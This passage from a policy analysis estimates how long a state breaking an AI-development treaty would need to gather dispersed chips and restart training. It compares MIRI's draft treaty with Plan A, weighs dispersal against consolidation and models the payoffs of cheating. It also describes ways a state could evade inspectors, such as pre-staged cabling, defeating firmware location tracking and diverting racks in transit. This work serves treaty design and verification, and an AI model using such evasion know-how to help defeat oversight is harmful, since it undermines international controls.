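The 1,389 racks hold about 25,000 compute trays. If 2 percent broke in transit, technicians would need to replace 500. Once they knew which trays were bad, ten people taking half an hour per tray could finish in three or four working days. A state without spares could take working trays from 28 racks to repair all the others.

Even if a tenth of the racks never worked again, training would take only 11 percent longer, which would add 13 days to a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and about one day to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Intermittent faults threaten the schedule more. If they stretched the final tests from one week to three, the extra two weeks would be longer than it takes to drive 4,000 kilometres twice.

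### Mixed chips

Chips from many small sites would probably include several generations. If half of the state's capacity were in GB200s and half in H100s, with the H100s packed 64 to a rack as at Colossus, the state would have 694 racks of GB200s and 1,953 of H100s. Installing them all at 20 racks a day would take 132 days.

Engineers can train one model on both GB200s and H100s by giving the slower H100s a smaller share of the data, but this takes extra work and isn't worth it for a short run. The state would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP after 71 days with only the GB200s, but after 157 days if it waited for the H100s as well. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, waiting would save only 18 days out of 279.

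The hardware's generation affects how long gathering the chips takes far more than distance does. At 20 racks a day, crews need 195 days to install 250,000 H100-equivalents as H100s, 69 days as GB200s, and about 20 days as Vera Rubin racks, using the generous conversion for Vera Rubin. Driving takes the same few days for all three, so as states switch to newer chips, the total delay will shrink and driving will make up more of it.

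### If power or the network is missing

The 1,389 racks draw 167 megawatts before cooling. A hall with only 50 megawatts for its racks could run about 400 of them. This limit would barely delay a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Installation would take 20 days and training 40, and the state would have its model after 73 days, compared with 70 if power were unlimited. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than a year.

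Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint on the growth of AI clusters, and think companies may respond by spreading a training run over several locations. A departing state could do the same with three or four medium-sized halls. Each hall would have its own installers, which would shorten installation, but the slower links between halls would lengthen the training run.

If there is no hall, construction sets the schedule. Even if builders matched the four-month record that Finke cites, crews could fetch and store the racks before the hall was ready, so driving them 500 or even 4,000 kilometres would add no time. Installation would then take 69 days and tests another week, for a total of 196 days including construction, or somewhat less if crews could fill the first rooms while builders finished the others. If Anyone Builds It's *article v chip consolidation* describes the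 same difficulty for states centralising chips under an agreement. They could locate large data centres in days or weeks, but gathering the chips could take longer because they might have to build more capacity first.

A missing network is easier to make up for if the parts are in stock. The cluster needs 100,000 links from the accelerators to the first layer of switches, and perhaps 200,000 more between switches. The crews in Memphis may have laid a similar number in about two months. At that pace, the departing state could start cabling on the day it left and finish before installers working at 20 racks a day had placed the last rack. At 140 racks a day, the cabling would become the slowest job, and the total at 2,000 kilometres would rise from 23 days to about 67. A state that had to buy its switches abroad would have to wait for a foreign supplier, which might refuse to sell.

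## Dispersal or consolidation: what proposed agreements say and what distance adds

The two most detailed proposed agreements, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the AI Futures Project, would put nearly all AI chips in monitored data centres. A state that broke such an agreement could start training within hours or days, so the other states would have to notice and respond just as fast. No published proposal seems to recommend dispersing the chips so that a state breaking the agreement would need weeks to gather them.

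### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI is a research group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI. Its draft treaty, written by Scher and colleagues, would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or giving an older model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. For any run above 10²² FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

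The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. That many chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. (The five years in the previous section assumed slower 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak.) A single GB200 rack has 11 times the computing capacity allowed outside a declared facility.

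An appendix to the draft gives the time that clusters of different sizes need to reach the limit, the deadline for registering them, and the methods that would help inspectors find them:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration | Value of satellite and aerial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 | high |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 | high |
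| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | some |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 | none |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | none |

Under the draft agreement's appendix, officials and foreign inspectors would go to the largest data centres on the first day to stop anyone smuggling chips out, with surveillance from the air. These data centres could usually stay where they are. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. This conflicts with Article V, which gives states 120 days to consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. That deadline is realistic for racks that have a finished hall to go to, since one site installing 20 racks a day could install 2,400 in 120 days.

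Article V doesn't limit how many facilities a state may have. It suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each one from an international airport within 12 hours, and it lets the treaty's technical body order a state to merge its sites if there are too many to monitor. A state could therefore spread 100,000 accelerators over 116 supervised sites without breaking the draft's rules, until the technical body ordered it to merge them.

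Scher and colleagues favor consolidation mainly because inspectors can't yet check reliably from a distance what a chip is doing, so they need physical access to it. Scher and colleagues also argue that consolidated chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable, and that a state is less likely to cheat if it expects others to disable its chips.

Consolidation of this kind makes it easier for other states to intervene before breakout is complete, but it doesn't lengthen breakout time, which may be very short. If one state accuses another of cheating, the draft's dispute procedure gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. In five days, 100,000 H100s could perform 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations, 43 times the limit. In an emergency, however, the draft lets other states skip the usual steps and go straight to "Protective Actions", which range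 from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments scrapped the existing chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to build what it needs for a breakout. They would keep the chips because people want to go on using existing AI models, and they are optimistic that good verification and the will to enforce the rules would be enough.

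A state that wants to leave the treaty lawfully must give 12 months' notice and, within that time, send its chips abroad or make them permanently unusable. A state that complied would have no usable chips left at home to gather. But as Scher and colleagues point out, North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards that negotiators could add. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing the chips' licences, or states could keep important AI hardware in third countries that would confiscate it if the owner withdrew.

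### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, describes an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters think the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project using the untraced 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a dangerous lead.

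Plan A covers the possible collapse of the deal more fully than MIRI's draft does. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, worries that data centres would keep growing during the agreement, so if it failed after some years, the two countries would resume their race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. He wants them to destroy every data centre built since the deal, to return to roughly where they started. After growth on that scale, the older data centres would hold only 1 to 10 percent of the total computing power, but they would still be ready for use.

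This threat works only if each side can reach the other's chips. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses the idea as mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). In its example, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and their chips need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China puts its data centres in Canada, and their chips need messages from the United States. If either country breaks the deal, the other stops sending messages and destroys the data centres.

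Distance matters here because the chips may have to cross a border. A longer road journey within one country adds only a few days, but if another government can stop the trucks, the racks may never arrive. An American government that wanted its chips back from Mongolia, for example, would have to get them out through Russia or China, Mongolia's only neighbours.

The essay raises several objections. Detecting a breach might take days, which could be too long if AI systems were already speeding up AI research. The cheating state might also copy its new model elsewhere just before losing its data centres. The threat is harder to arrange with more than two parties. If China were responsible for destroying Europe's chips, for example, the United States would have to trust China to do it. The essay's main objection is that states might not carry out the threat, because a country that destroyed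 its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own in return.

Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the planners themselves see a roughly 48 percent chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one person who worked on the scenario would rather heavily restrict the supply of chips than build many more data centres, and thinks the restriction alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. It would also leave fewer chips to gather or destroy if the agreement failed.

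### The case for dispersal

A state can start a forbidden training run in a hall of connected racks without moving any hardware. The hall looks the same as before, so inspectors have to work out from software or measurements whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. A rack being shipped out is much easier to interpret. MIRI's draft requires 14 days' notice and prior approval before anyone transfers chips, so an unannounced shipment would be a breach unless it was an emergency transfer, which a state can report afterwards. A state could use this exception to explain its first few truckloads, but a hundred would be hard to explain that way.

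Gathering chips also takes the cooperation of many people. In the 116-site example, the government needs crews, drivers and building managers across the country, any of whom could refuse, stall or tell a foreign inspector. NTT, for example, ordered Elon Musk's movers out of its building in Sacramento. But a government can overrule a landlord, and even if ten of the 116 sites refused to hand over their racks, it would lose only 9 percent of its chips. Such resistance would do more to warn other states than to stop the move.

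The greatest advantage is that other states have time to respond in steps. If gathering takes 82 days, they can demand an explanation, wait the full five days for it, impose sanctions and still have more than two months to negotiate before training starts. A detection delay of several days, which worries Forethought, would take up little of this time. Even a government that held out five times as long as Iraq did after the convoy photographs would give in before training started.

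If other states decided to use force, the receiving hall would be an obvious target. Destroying its power supply while most of the racks were still in transit could delay training by months without destroying many chips. A state that expected this might prepare several halls, but it would then have to divide its technicians among them or fill the halls one after another.

However, dispersal can't enforce MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a site with 12 GB200 racks could exceed it without moving any chips. Dispersal would suit an agreement with a limit nearer 10²⁶ FLOP, because 12 racks would take about a year and a half to reach that limit at the speeds in the draft's appendix.

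Even that margin would shrink if researchers kept finding better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. To keep each site as harmless as before, the agreement would have to reduce 12 racks per site to four after one year and to one or two after the next, so the number of sites would keep growing. The draft tries to stop such research because inspectors would otherwise have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

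### Noticing the move

The sooner other states notice that someone is removing racks, the more of the reassembly time they have to respond. People or cameras at the sites would detect the removal at once, while remote methods would be slower and less certain. A site with 12 GB200 racks, which would fit on one truck, has 2,160 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues expect satellite images to give only some help with sites in this size range, and electricity data almost none.

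Chips that report their location could help, but they can't report while they are in a crate without power. Inspectors would see a rack stop reporting when a crew unplugged it and start again only when another crew switched it on, after most of the work of moving it was done. A rack could also stop reporting because of a power cut, a repair or a broken connection. If a thousand racks at a hundred sites stopped reporting in the same week, inspectors would have good reason to investigate, but they still wouldn't know where the racks were going.

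The location checks that Hendrycks and colleagues propose are too coarse to show every move between two sites in the same region. For a longer move, the checks could confirm the destination as the first racks came online. At 20 racks a day, crews would then need more than two months to install the rest.

Current chips don't have this kind of tracking. Scher and colleagues suggest adding it through firmware updates, perhaps together with security patches that owners want anyway. But owners could decline the updates, and a capable government could probably defeat the tracking. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls that would work against a competent state that fears getting caught would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen no significant progress by late 2025. Replacing old chips with new ones would take even longer, though they think technicians could retrofit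 existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

An early dispersal agreement would therefore depend mostly on people, cameras and seals at the sites. Inspectors could seal the network cables and the bolts or brackets that hold each rack in place, so that moving a rack would leave a trace. Seals help only if someone checks them often or they send a signal when they break.

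### The case for consolidation

Supervising accelerators takes more people when they are spread across many sites. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so keeping two inspectors on duty at each of 116 sites would take almost 1,200 people to watch 100,000 accelerators. Cameras would reduce that number, but someone would still have to respond quickly when a camera failed or showed something odd. A single hall with the same racks might need a few dozen people at its doors and loading docks.

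The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. If an AI inspectorate monitored 700 sites with 12 GB200 racks each, it would supervise about 600,000 accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had installed more than that at its two Memphis-area sites by June 2026. An agreement could use larger sites, but each could then do more forbidden training with the chips it already had.

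Dispersal would also require moving a huge amount of hardware. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Kokotajlo's view that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. To disperse it, governments would have to find or build hundreds of small sites and transport nearly all of the racks to them. Twelve GB200 racks need about 1.4 megawatts before cooling, far more than an ordinary office building can supply. With thousands of racks in transit for months, a state would have many chances to divert some to a secret site and report them as broken or lost.

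Small sites are also harder to guard. A criminal group could more easily steal a few servers from a building with two guards than from a large data centre with fences, patrols and a controlled gate. Scher and colleagues want strong physical security and tamper-resistant equipment at every monitored facility, and paying for this at a hundred sites would be expensive.

The main argument against consolidation is still that a state could start training quickly. Once it had expelled the inspectors from a hall with 100,000 connected H100s, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days at the speeds given in the appendix. Other states would have those 12 days to respond, plus any time the engineers needed to switch the chips from their permitted work.

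Because driving accounts for so little of the delay, an agreement could create much of it without dispersing the racks. If the owners of a consolidated data centre removed the network between its racks, a state leaving the agreement would have to lay up to 300,000 cables before it could train on all 100,000 accelerators. At the pace in Memphis, that would take about two months. Without the network, each GB200 rack could still run permitted models on its own.

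This would need fewer inspectors than 116 sites, and they could easily see whether the switches and cables were missing. But laying cables inside a closed building is much harder to see from outside than a convoy, so if the state expelled the inspectors, other governments would know that it had broken the agreement but not how far the work had got. A state could also store switches and pre-cut, labelled cables in advance, and so finish in much less than two months. Inspectors would have to look for such stocks, much as they would look for empty racks or a spare hall under a dispersal agreement.

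### What extra days are worth

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much reassembly time could help an agreement last. If the follower secretly resumes development during the pause, it advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods. Copying accounts for 81 percent of its progress at first, but less as it catches up. The follower's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the response window shrinks from 12 months to 5.74 months over two years.

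Gan then asks how short this window can become before the agreement stops being worth its cost. In the example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats and nobody notices in time, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors have a chance *m* of finding a secret programme each month, the chance that they miss it for the whole window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay if

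3.2 e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.056. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.89 months without rounding.

Reassembly time would delay the start of a secret programme and so lengthen the window. The dates below are interpolated between Gan's figures and account for growth in the follower's computing power while it gathers its chips. A month of delay is therefore worth slightly less than the four months estimated in the opening section.

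| Reassembly time added to Gan's model | Last month in which the agreement is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| 5 days (the difference between driving 500 and 4,000 km) | 19.5 |
| 33 days (70 racks a day, 2,000 km) | 22.6 |
| 82 days (20 racks a day, 2,000 km) | about 29 |

The longer drive extends the agreement by less than three weeks. The full 82 days would extend it almost to the end of the three-year pause in Gan's example. After month 29, the follower could not catch up before the pause ended, so cheating would no longer give it the advantage assumed in the model.

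The dates depend heavily on Gan's payoffs and costs. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start. The follower's relative strength also matters. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, which is already below the critical value. Adding 82 days of reassembly would lengthen this to about 6.6 months, still slightly below it. The model also treats the follower as having won once it passes the leader's frozen level, although in Gan's calibration the leader would restart after the pause and still reach the final milestone first.

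Gan's inspectors are looking for a secret programme, and at the start of the pause the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would take 31 months on average to find one. Under supervised dispersal, supervisors standing next to the racks would know about cheating on the first day. This would remove most of the uncertainty about whether a state was cheating, and the outcome would depend on what the other states could do about it.

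In Gan's model, the leader responds by restarting its own AI development. But if the agreement has dispersed the leader's chips too, it must gather them before it can restart. Neither side gains time on the other if both need 82 days. But if one side has quietly prepared and needs only 33, it gets a seven-week head start, enough for four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 GB200s. In that case, dispersal could favour the state that had planned to break the agreement.

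In the model, the last month in which the agreement is worthwhile falls from 18.9 to 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and to 10.9 if it needs two. Dispersal therefore works best when other states can respond without using their own dispersed chips, for instance through sanctions, cyberattacks or strikes on the hall receiving the chips. Dispersal would also help against a smaller country if the major powers kept some of their own chips ready for use, but smaller countries might not accept such unequal terms.

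### Training without moving the chips

A state might avoid most of this work by leaving its chips where they are and training one model across many sites. Better methods for training over slow connections would make moving the chips less necessary, so dispersal would gain less time. MIRI's draft guards against this by treating chips as one cluster if the connections between their servers total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on one task. Twenty-five gigabits a second is very little for training, since a single H100 in a large cluster often has its own 400-gigabit link. Scher and colleagues also list devices that limit network speed among the equipment for monitored facilities. In Plan A, slow outside connections serve another purpose, because copying a model out of a data centre over them would take decades. But a government leaving the agreement could remove the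 speed-limiting devices much faster than it could move a thousand racks. The limits would last longer if the small sites had no fast fibre connection, because the government would then have to lay new cable to each of them.
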